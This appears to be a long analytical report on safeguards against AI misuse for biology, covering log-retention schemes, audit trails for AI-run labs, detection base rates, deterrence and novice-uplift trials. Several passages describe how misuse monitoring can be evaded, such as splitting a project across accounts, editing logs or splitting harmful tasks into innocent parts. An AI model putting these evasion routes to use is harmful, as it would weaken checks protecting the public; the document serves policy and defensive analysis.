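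The storage period also limits which patterns the software can find. With a 30-day window, it can't compare a question from January with one from April unless something caused it to keep the earlier one. Most of the companies' examples come from cybersecurity, but this limit may matter more in biology because laboratory projects often take months. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argues for storing data for a meaningful period but doesn't claim that detection requires specifically 30 days.

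### The retention dispute of 2026

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day it designated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "covered models" that need additional safeguards. The rule required Anthropic to keep prompts and answers from these models for 30 days on every platform, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Individual subscribers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, which could keep that arrangement for older models but had to turn retention on to use the new ones. After 30 days, the system deletes the data unless a classifier has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

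Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers understood the reason for the rule but still found it difficult to use the models. A business that lets another supplier hold its data may have to notify its own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Regulated firms also have rules about who may see legally privileged documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Many firms wanted their own staff, who have the training and clearance, to review such material.

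Some organisations objected to disclosure of any kind. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. A laboratory with unpublished results might object for the same reason.

Thieves can also steal stored logs, and courts can demand them, even if the company restricts its own reviewers. In 2025, a court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention because it didn't store their data.

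In an August risk report, Anthropic said it expected the rule to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and to threaten its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

OpenAI took a different approach with Private Safety Processing, a system it previewed on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer's conversations stay in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys the customer controls. Software looks for patterns across related conversations. When it finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate and may choose to share the conversations, for example to appeal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero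 data retention* reported that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, and that *The Wall Street Journal* saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

A day after OpenAI's post, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its own rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of activity for serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons capabilities and signs of stolen passwords or keys. Flags go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. Anthropic doesn't charge for the scheme, but customers who use their own storage pay their cloud provider for that storage.

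The two companies began with opposite policies and arrived at fairly similar designs. Both faced the same technical issue, which the DeepLearning.AI article raised before OpenAI released its technical paper. Software has to decrypt a conversation to analyse it, so a company's systems may still be able to see the data even if the company promises that its employees can't.

Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, describes in *Improving Safety with Privacy* how a customer could check that only the agreed scanner reads its data, without relying on the company's word. With confidential computing, the scanning software runs in a protected part of a processor that the computer's operator can't look into. With remote attestation, the hardware gives the customer cryptographic evidence of which program is running there. Tetali lists software updates, appeals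 and incidents among the remaining difficulties. An update, for instance, replaces the program the customer agreed to with one it hasn't examined.

### Where the two schemes stood in late November

By late November 2026, OpenAI's documentation described Private Safety Processing as a form of zero data retention for customers who set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. It also cited an appendix to the technical white paper that the company had promised for September.

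The same documentation contains two exceptions to zero data retention. OpenAI can apply either one by giving a particular customer advance written notice that a model is no longer eligible for zero data retention. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and its staff don't review the content unless the law requires it. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Safety Retention is an exception to the August preview's promise that OpenAI's staff would not get access to content even when the system flagged it.

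Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a phased rollout of its scheme beginning in autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible organisations can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. The usual classifiers still screen each request, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. But these customers are monitored less than the June rule required, because the scanner has no stored conversations to compare.

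The temporary offer covers only the Fable models, so a biologist with access to Mythos 5.2 stays under the 30-day rule. Keeping the rule in this case seems sensible, because filters block fewer of that biologist's requests and guarding against misuse therefore depends more on the stored record.

### Three arrangements compared

| | Provider holds the content and may read it | Customer holds it and software reads it | Nobody keeps it |
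|---|---|---|---|
| What it can detect | Dangerous single requests, and patterns within the storage period, including ones that investigators think of later | Dangerous single requests, and the patterns that the software looks for | Dangerous single requests |
| Who can investigate | The provider's approved reviewers | The customer, and the provider if the customer shares the content | Nobody, unless the user saved the conversation |
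| Cost to privacy | Another company stores sensitive work, and reviewers, thieves or courts may gain access | Outside software reads the work, and the customer has to protect the stored copy | Low, though classifiers still process each request |

A provider that holds the content can also compare activity across customers. Someone with accounts at a university and a start-up could split a project between the two, and neither organisation would see both halves. If each customer's data stays in its own cloud account, the provider would need to pool at least some signals to notice the split.

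Customer-held storage also gives the customer more work because, as Help Net Security points out, a regulated firm now needs staff to review the alerts. A large bank already has a security team for this, but a biotechnology company with twelve employees may not. A security team, like a university's insider-threat lead, may also know too little biology to judge the alerts. Since attackers are rare, most alerts will probably concern honest scientists, who will have to explain their work to whoever is on duty.

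Who should keep and read the logs probably depends on the customer's access tier. If a bank uses Fable to write software, letting it hold its own logs only slightly weakens protection against biological misuse, because the public model's filters still apply. An organisation with access to the restricted biology model could do more harm, so there is a stronger case for letting the provider investigate.

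### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's stolen key, the bank wants to know and can cancel the key at once. But at a small company, the founder may be both the person misusing the model and the only person who receives the alerts. The alerts then show what the software has detected to the founder, who also controls the storage and may be able to delete the evidence.

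Under OpenAI's design, OpenAI at least receives the category and severity of the alert, so it can suspend the account without the founder's cooperation. But a weapons project and a vaccine company flagged by mistake could both produce the same label, such as "biology, severe". If OpenAI asked for an explanation, the founder could respond with a handful of innocent conversations.

A hash chain would make this harder. If the provider had received each new code as the work went on, it could ask for every record between two dates and check that none had changed. The founder could still refuse, but could no longer pass off an edited log as complete. The provider could treat a refusal as grounds for closing the account.

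Anthropic's announcement describes flags going directly to the customer and doesn't mention a copy for Anthropic. Anthropic's classifiers would still screen individual requests, but if the customer is the wrongdoer, a pattern visible only across many conversations might go unnoticed by anyone else. Anthropic could close this gap by receiving a limited signal, as OpenAI does, or by sending the most serious alerts to an independent reviewer as well as the customer.

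Safety Retention gives OpenAI another way to respond, but OpenAI has to notify the customer first. A guilty customer could then stop or move to another provider. Safety Retention also can't recover conversations that OpenAI never kept, so it mainly helps against someone who continues after a warning.

Both companies limit these privacy arrangements to eligible customers, which should exclude many front companies. A dishonest member of an approved organisation's security team is harder to exclude. The organisation could send each alert to two people in different departments, so that neither could dismiss it alone. At a university, one of the two could be a biosafety officer who understands the research. This wouldn't help if the whole organisation were involved, as it might be in a state weapons programme.

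### When an AI agent runs the laboratory

All of these logs describe conversations, but AI agents can now operate laboratory equipment too. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University whose agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. In one demonstration, it stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. The work involved only DNA and related molecules, without cells or animals, and people still prepared the chemicals, refilled supplies and dealt with some equipment failures.

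If Doyle asked such a laboratory to find the best conditions for copying a harmless piece of DNA, at least two logs would describe the experiment. The model's log would contain her request, the agent's plan and the commands it sent. The robot's log would contain volumes, positions and times, but the user listed might be only the software account that controls the robot. An investigator with only the robot's log could see what the machine did but not who requested it or why.

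*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that carry out physical experiments, distinguishes between the conditions a system commanded, those it produced and those it observed. An agent may order a robot to add five microlitres of liquid, but a blocked tube might deliver three. An unexpected reading may come from the sample, from equipment that has drifted out of adjustment or from the measurement itself. The model's log is good evidence only of the command. To find out whether someone made a dangerous material or only asked for it, an investigator also needs the instrument's records and perhaps the sample.

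The laboratory can connect these records by giving each experiment a run number and attaching it to the request and to every command, instrument entry and sample label. The machines' clocks also have to agree. Anthropic has opened a research preview of a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices, and such a specification could require all devices to use the experiment's run number.

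Even then, a technician may put the wrong tube in the robot, by mistake or on purpose, and the model's log and the robot's log may agree but describe the wrong material. Cameras, barcodes or a second person's signature could help here, although none confirms what is inside a correctly labelled tube.

Different organisations may also keep their parts of the record for different lengths of time. OpenAI warns in its documentation that when a model sends data to an outside tool, the tool's operator applies its own retention policy. The model provider might delete Doyle's conversation after 30 days while the laboratory keeps its instrument files for years. By the time someone has a reason to investigate, the files could show exactly what the robot did but no longer be traceable to her request.

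Deciding who is responsible is also difficult. Doyle asked for the experiment, someone else may have configured the agent, a technician loaded the samples, and the laboratory's head pays for the equipment. Turner wants such laboratories to screen experiments before they start, control access and keep good records of who authorised the work. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, also says the laboratory would need explicit steps for human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

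An authorisation is of little use unless it applies to a particular plan. The laboratory could compute a hash of the plan that Doyle's supervisor approved and have the equipment check the current plan against it before each stage. If the agent changed the plan overnight, the hash would no longer match, and the equipment would wait for a new approval. But agents are useful partly because they adapt after each result. If every small adjustment needed approval, experiments would stall, and tired supervisors would start approving changes without reading them. The supervisor could instead approve a range, such as any temperature between two limits, and require a new decision for a different organism or DNA sequence.

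The record also can't reverse a completed experiment. AutoDNA tests its instrument code in a simulation before running it, which may catch an attempt to measure a sample before it is in place. A dangerous experiment with no technical errors would pass that test, so Turner calls for a separate assessment of what the experiment is meant to do.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires logging only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and policing, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices. In November 2025,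 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Whatever the date, most of the activity in Doyle's log would probably fall outside this duty. The list of sensitive uses doesn't include biological research, and the Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Asking a general model about viruses doesn't make it high-risk. But an agent that acts as a safety component of laboratory machinery might be covered.

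Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. They can hardly do this without some records, but the Act doesn't require them to store every prompt or set a retention period. California's frontier AI law similarly requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but doesn't require them to log ordinary use.

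Some older laboratory rules are more specific. Since 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration has required secure, time-stamped audit trails for many electronic records that drug companies keep under its rules, and later changes may not obscure earlier entries. If an AI agent creates or alters one of these records, the company needs an audit trail regardless of the AI developer's retention policy. The FDA wrote this rule to make drug data trustworthy, but the audit trails could also help investigators look into misuse.

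The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, allows companies to keep personal data only for as long as they need it for a stated purpose. The Next Web notes that European buyers find provider-held logs awkward to approve under the regulation.

US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so the company keeps flagged images for manual review even when a customer has zero data retention. For suspected work on biological weapons, OpenAI relies instead on its own terms, according to its documentation, including its right to move a customer to Safety Retention.

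## What theory predicts about detection and deterrence

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued for hosting powerful models because developers can then vet and monitor users and withdraw capabilities that turn out to be harmful. The amount of misuse that access tiers and audit trails can stop depends on how rare attackers are, how often they give themselves away, how quickly somebody responds, and what attackers do when they meet a barrier. The calculations below show how these factors matter. Their inputs are illustrative unless a source is named.

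### Rare attackers and false alarms

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10 are attackers. Its monitoring software flags 90% of attackers and 1% of honest users, which comes to 9 attackers and about 10,000 honest users. A reviewer who opens a flagged account at random has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an attacker, even though the software classifies 99% of users correctly.

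These error rates are not especially pessimistic. GPT-4, instructed to sort prompts into harmful and harmless, ranked first in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025). It detected 86.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones. Newer models may do better, but even with a tenth as many false positives, about 1,000 honest users would be flagged along with the 9 attackers. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar effect in software that detects AI agents under an attacker's control. When 2% of the cases were attacks, one detector with a good overall score raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

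The base rate is the share of guilty people in the group being tested. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a study of lie-detector tests for US government employees, found that the base rate affected the number of false alarms per true alarm far more than the test's accuracy did. In a 2002 statement of the same title, Fienberg, who chaired the study committee, described a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees and 10 spies. About 1,600 people would fail a test sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies. If the agency relaxed the test so that only about 40 innocent people failed, it would catch 2 spies.

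Terrorists are even rarer. In *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, Sageman (2021) estimates that about 3 new jihadist terrorists emerge per 100 million people a year in Western countries, and concludes that imperfect warning signs will mostly pick out sympathisers who never turn to violence. The Intercept (2017) reported an earlier hypothetical example of his, in which police jail everyone who fits a terrorist profile. The profile catches all 22 terrorists who emerge in a year but is wrong about 1% of 25 million Muslims, so police also jail 250,000 people by mistake.

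The damage from a false alarm depends on the response to it. Schneier, in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, notes that banks can tolerate false alarms about credit-card fraud because each one requires only a phone call. For an AI developer, passing one question to a weaker model is closer to that phone call than closing a laboratory's account, which could interrupt months of work. With 10,000 false flags, a developer can't reasonably ban a user over a single flag.

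A further check can remove most of the false alarms. If another system with the same error rates examines the flagged accounts, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the original software, about 8 attackers and 100 honest users remain, few enough for a small team to investigate properly. Taipale (2007) made a similar argument to the US Senate in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, in reply to critics who thought that searching large databases for terrorists was hopeless. He accepted that a 99.9% accurate test, applied once to 300 million people including 3,000 terrorists, would flag about 100 innocent people for each terrorist. But he argued that real systems work in several stages, start with a higher-risk group and follow links between suspects.

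Real checks are seldom independent, however, because they tend to use the same evidence. If Ruth Doyle's questions about viral vectors set off one classifier, they will probably set off another that learned from similar examples. A human reviewer may also tend to believe the alert. The National Research Council warned that polygraph examiners who see a colleague's verdict first will agree more often but probably judge less accurately. If half of the wrongly flagged users also fail the later check, about 5,000 remain flagged instead of 100. A good cover story may also fool both the software and the reviewer. A call to Doyle's university would provide different evidence, but it would do little to catch an insider whose project is real. Taipale's links between suspects are also less useful for catching a novice who works alone.

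Access tiers reduce false flags by making the monitored group smaller. If 10,000 approved users include one attacker, the same software raises about 100 false flags, compared with 10,000 in the larger group. But better vetting also makes attackers rarer among approved users, which gives reviewers more reason to assume that any flag is a mistake and makes it easier for an insider to escape scrutiny.

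The same records are far more informative when investigators already have a lead. According to the National Research Council, someone who fails one type of polygraph test has an 81% chance of being deceptive if half the people tested are guilty, but only a 0.4% chance if one in 1,000 is. Suppose a DNA supplier reports a suspicious order, and investigators narrow the possible customers down to 20 AI accounts, one of which belongs to an attacker. The software from the opening example would have a 90% chance of flagging the attacker's account and less than a 20% chance of wrongly flagging any of the others. Jonas and Harper likewise argue in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that security agencies should concentrate on finding and combining information about specific suspects. This is a reason for AI developers to keep logs even if searching them for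 unknown attackers produces mostly false alarms.

### Repeated chances to notice

A long project gives the developer many chances to notice something. If each request has a probability p of raising a flag, the probability that it passes unnoticed is 1 − p. For n requests to pass unnoticed, this has to happen n times in a row, so the probability of at least one flag is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each request has a 5% chance of being flagged, an attacker who sends thirty has about a 79% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.95³⁰). Weak monitoring could therefore catch most long projects, but *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that the developer must be able to tie the requests to one stable identity.

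The formula also assumes that each request has an independent chance of being flagged. But if the software doesn't recognise a certain kind of project at all, thirty requests are no more likely to raise a flag than one. In each row of this table, one request from an average attacker has a 5% chance of raising a flag.

| How detection varies between attackers | Flagged after 1 request | Flagged after 30 requests |
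|---|---|---|
| 5% per request for everyone | 5% | 79% |
| 10% per request for half of them, zero for the others | 5% | 48% |
| Certain for one attacker in twenty, zero for the others | 5% | 5% |

A developer that tested its software only on single requests could not tell which row it was in. It would need to follow whole projects, including kinds the software's designers had not thought of.

Robert Hanssen spied for 15 years while working for the FBI. The National Research Council judged that three polygraph tests during that time would probably not have exposed him before he had done considerable damage. It also found that many security officials believed someone who passes a test is "cleared", and warned agencies not to relax other precautions on that basis. An AI developer could make the same mistake about a customer with a long, clean record.

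Honest users also send many requests. If each harmless request has a 1% chance of raising a flag, a user who sends thirty has a 26% chance of raising at least one. Among a million such users, about 260,000 would be flagged. To flag only 1% of them, the developer would need a false positive rate of roughly one in 3,000 per request. Cross-session analysis therefore has to weigh a user's whole history, because a rule that acted on any single flag would eventually act against a large share of honest users.

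### Detecting misuse in time

A flag prevents harm only if people can act on it early enough:

time until the flag + time to review it + time to respond < time until the harm

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) builds this idea into a test of software that monitors AI agents. It defines a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. A flag raised after the window closes is too late, and one raised before it opens may interrupt harmless work. When attackers had split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, the software was good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones but poor at raising its first flag inside the window.

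When a single answer is dangerous, the user has the information almost immediately, so no review of the log can finish first. A log could still help the police intervene during any laboratory work that follows, but closing the account would no longer stop the project.

The developer has more time to respond when a project needs continuing help. Suppose an attacker sends thirty requests evenly over 180 days, each with an independent 5% chance of a flag, and causes harm on the last day. If review and response together take 15 days, a flag must come by the twenty-seventh request, on day 162, for the developer to act in time. The chance of that is about 75%, only slightly below the 79% chance of a flag at any point.

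If a better AI model lets the same attacker finish in 30 days, with one request a day, the flag has to come by day 14. The chance of stopping the attack falls to 51%, even though the software is as accurate as before. If the project takes ten days, the chance is zero. A more capable model can therefore weaken monitoring by speeding up the work, unless reviewers also become faster.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer that promises to correct any safeguard failure within a month. That would be too slow if a user could cause large-scale harm in a few days, but might be fast enough if a novice needed months. In their example simulation, risk took three months to pass the acceptable level after the safeguards suddenly failed. They chose the inputs for illustration, so neither the three months nor the 180 days above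 is a measurement.

International nuclear inspectors have long worked with a similar deadline. Larrimore (2012), in *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept*, quotes the aim of their safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes inspection guidance that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. An AI developer could set its review times in the same way, but it would need to estimate how long each kind of project would take and revise the estimate whenever a new model made the work faster.

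### When punishment deters

Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime and punishment, traces the theory back to the Enlightenment philosopher Cesare Beccaria, who thought that certain punishment, even if moderate, makes a stronger impression than cruel punishment. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that a person will refrain from a crime if:

p × S > G

In theory, the threat of punishment deters a person when pS > G, where p is the probability of punishment, S is how bad the punishment would be for that person, and G is what they expect to gain. With a gain of 10 and a punishment of 100, a 5% probability is too low, because the expected punishment is only 5. To deter this person, investigators could raise the probability above 10%, or legislators could more than double the punishment.

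In the formula, raising the probability of punishment works as well as lengthening the sentence. Durlauf and Nagin hold the product of probability and sentence length constant to compare the two. Research on actual offenders favours certainty. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment, and Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. One reason may be that, as the US Office of Justice Programs notes, criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes. Paternoster and Iovanni discuss another possibility, that severity matters only once punishment is likely enough to make the threat credible.

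For AI misuse, this suggests that longer prison terms would add little if people believed nobody could trace their requests. A developer that tells users about its logs doesn't have to reveal exactly what triggers a flag. The National Research Council thought that some uncertainty about the threshold probably strengthens deterrence. But a developer can't rely on bluffing for long. Fienberg said of polygraphs that "in the long run, utility depends on validity," because a polygraph deters people only while they believe it is accurate.

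Nagin also distinguishes police who catch offenders afterwards from police whose presence prevents the offence, whom he calls sentinels. He considers the sentinel role the main source of deterrence from policing. A classifier that visibly blocks a request is closer to a sentinel, while a log that someone reads a week later is closer to police who catch offenders afterwards. If the comparison holds, users may respond more strongly to a refusal or an identity check than to a statement in the terms of service that their use is logged.

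Insiders have more to lose than most people if they are caught. Nagin notes that an arrest can bring disgrace and end a career, and that these informal consequences may be far worse than the legal penalty. A scientist like Doyle could lose her position after an internal inquiry, even without a conviction. Deterrence might therefore work fairly well on approved researchers, the group that legitimacy checks are worst at stopping.

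Deterrence works badly on people who expect to die in the attack. A long prison sentence doesn't frighten them, and they may even count death as part of the gain. RAND's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* (2017) describes how ISIS promised attackers fame and rewards in the afterlife. For such attackers, S may be close to zero or even negative, and raising p does not deter them.

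State protection affects p instead. Nagin notes that the probability of punishment is the product of the probabilities of several steps. Suppose investigators have a 50% chance of identifying an offender, an 80% chance of then arresting them and a 90% chance of then securing a punishment. The overall chance of punishment is 36%. A perfect audit trail that raised the chance of identification to 100% would double it to 72%. If a government sheltered the offender and the chance of arrest was 1%, the same improvement would raise the overall chance from 0.45% to 0.9%.

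Safeguards can still discourage such people by making success less likely or more laborious. Clymer and colleagues model the added labour by estimating how much time safeguards add to each hazardous request, then comparing the total with how long novices are willing to persist. Suppose a project needs 60 requests and takes 30 days without safeguards but 90 days with them. If half of the novices would persist for 30 days and only a tenth for 90, the number who finish falls by 80%. Delay doesn't depend on fear of punishment, so it could stop someone who is willing to die but impatient. It would do less to stop a state programme, which can assign staff to the problem and wait.

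### Attackers who go elsewhere

An attacker who gives up on one AI model may simply use another. Suppose 100 attackers would succeed with a certain model, and a gate stops 80 of them. If 60% of those 80 have an equally good alternative, 48 switch to it and succeed anyway. The gate has prevented 32 cases, or 32%:

cases prevented = share stopped × share without an equal alternative = 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32

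Suppose a developer's access controls block 80% of would-be misusers, but 60% of would-be misusers have an alternative, such as another developer's model. The controls then prevent 32% of misuse, and perfect controls would prevent only 40%. Halving the share with an alternative to 30%, without improving the controls, would raise the figure to 56%. Once its controls are reasonably good, a developer may therefore gain more from persuading other developers to adopt similar checks than from perfecting its own.

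The alternative also has to be equally good, which is a strong condition. If the 48 attackers who switch are only half as likely to succeed with the other model, another 24 fail on average, and the total again rises to 56%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a consensus that people should judge the risk of open-weight models against existing alternatives, an approach it calls marginal risk, and the same comparison applies to a gate.

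Crime research gives some reason to doubt that everyone switches. Nagin reports that when police concentrated on high-crime places, evaluations found no material shift of crime into the immediate surroundings. But switching may be easier for an attacker, who may need only a download, than for a burglar, who may face unfamiliar ground and other police on another street. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model also escapes the audit trail. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes resources and expertise, so the risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The 60% in the example would probably be too high for many novices and too low for a state programme.

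### How far to trust the numbers

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows enough about attackers to fill in these formulas, because very few people have tried to cause mass harm with biology or chemistry. Expert estimates are available, but they are opinions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities. Subject knowledge may not make such estimates reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that generalists with strong forecasting records predicted the results of a laboratory trial of AI assistance better than biosecurity or virology experts did.

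The National Research Council declined to recommend a numerical cost-benefit analysis of polygraph screening because the evidence for many of the inputs was too weak, and it was struck by how little research there was on what produces deterrence. It still calculated false alarms, but warned readers not to take the exact figures literally and said the orders of magnitude would probably hold. Clymer and colleagues defend their own calculation by arguing that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but they urge caution where a decision depends on the model's details.

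If the million users include 100 attackers instead of 10, the software flags 90 attackers and still flags about 10,000 honest people, so more than 99% of its alerts remain false. A developer can plan for that without knowing the number of attackers precisely. The displacement result is much more sensitive to its assumptions. If 10% of the attackers stopped by the gate have an equal alternative, the gate prevents 72% of cases, but if 90% have one, it prevents 8%. Before spending heavily on a stricter gate, a developer would therefore learn more from testing what attackers could do with other models than from a better estimate of the number of attackers.

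## What controlled experiments show

Researchers can't run experiments on real attackers, because they can't recruit people who are planning a mass killing and couldn't responsibly leave half of them without safeguards for comparison. They have tested narrower questions instead. A hospital trial measured whether staff stop breaking a rule when they learn that somebody has noticed. Uplift trials measure roughly how much help people lose when a developer refuses them. Refusal tests measure how well a model distinguishes dangerous questions from harmless ones.

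### A warning email in a hospital

Hospitals have an insider problem much like the one AI developers face. Staff need broad access to patients' records, and some look up people they aren't treating. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied this at a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, its monitoring software flagged 444 medical staff who had opened a record without permission and without being on the patient's care team. A random 219 of them received an email that night saying that the hospital had identified them as having opened a record without a known work-related purpose, and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

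By the end of July, 4 of the people who got the email (2%) had committed another violation, compared with 90 of those who didn't (40%). Those 90 people committed 326 further violations, an average of more than three each. The email worked even though the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

The software logged both groups throughout, and the only difference was whether people knew it had caught them. This fits Nagin's conclusion that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the penalty. It also suggests that an audit trail deters little if users see no sign that anyone reads it. A developer might deter more misuse by notifying users soon after a suspicious request than by mentioning logging in its terms of service.

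The paper's title calls the trial nonrandomised, but its methods section describes random selection, and its paragraph on statistics contains a sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs that seems to belong to a different paper. Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The gap between 2% and 40% is far too large to be chance, but it would be good for someone without a commercial interest to repeat the trial.

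The bigger problem is that the result may not apply to a determined attacker. Most of the repeat offenders seem to have been curious about one person, since 313 of the 326 further violations involved the same patient as the first. The threat of punishment should work best on people like them, who risk their careers for little gain. Someone planning an attack expects to gain much more from continuing. They could also respond to a warning by switching to another model, whereas a nurse has nowhere else to look up the same record.

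A hospital can also define the offence precisely, because it knows who is treating whom. An AI developer has no comparable record of who has a legitimate reason to ask about viruses, so many of its warnings would go to honest scientists. The trial also can't show whether monitoring prevents a first offence, because all 444 people in it had already committed one. A developer could get more relevant evidence by sending notices to a random half of the users it flags for minor violations, although most of them, like the people in the trial, would probably be curious rather than malicious.

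### What AI help is worth to a novice

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that is the best available measurement of the help a filter blocks. The 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to work alone on five harmless tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

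Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference isn't statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial had little chance of detecting a real difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

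Other measurements leaned in favour of the AI group, which was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after seeing the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

This ratio can be turned into an estimate of what a perfect filter would achieve. If AI makes success R times as likely, and attackers have no other model to turn to, then withholding it prevents this share of successes:

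1 − 1/R

If R is 1.42, a perfect filter would have prevented about 30% of successes among novices using mid-2025 models. It would have prevented 62% at the top of the range for R and none at the bottom, where the AI gave no help.

The result surprised many people. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. One popular explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which is consistent with this explanation.

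But tacit knowledge may be only part of the explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set before starting any practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones, but many of them had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people started the practical work with an approach that could have succeeded, and 12 of them succeeded.

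The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count. Nobody can know whether the people with the wrong pieces would have failed anyway. But better models can give better advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 2025 result is thus a poor guide to how much a current model would help a novice.

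### Newer trials

Most trials published since then did not involve laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on biology problems that can be solved at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the participants were not getting all the help available.

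The 4.16 multiple starts from a low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the study, reports average accuracy of 5% without AI and 17% with it. Those averages give a smaller ratio than 4.16, presumably because the researchers combined the tasks differently. Someone who is wrong five times out of six is not yet a competent virologist, though a patient attacker could try more than once.

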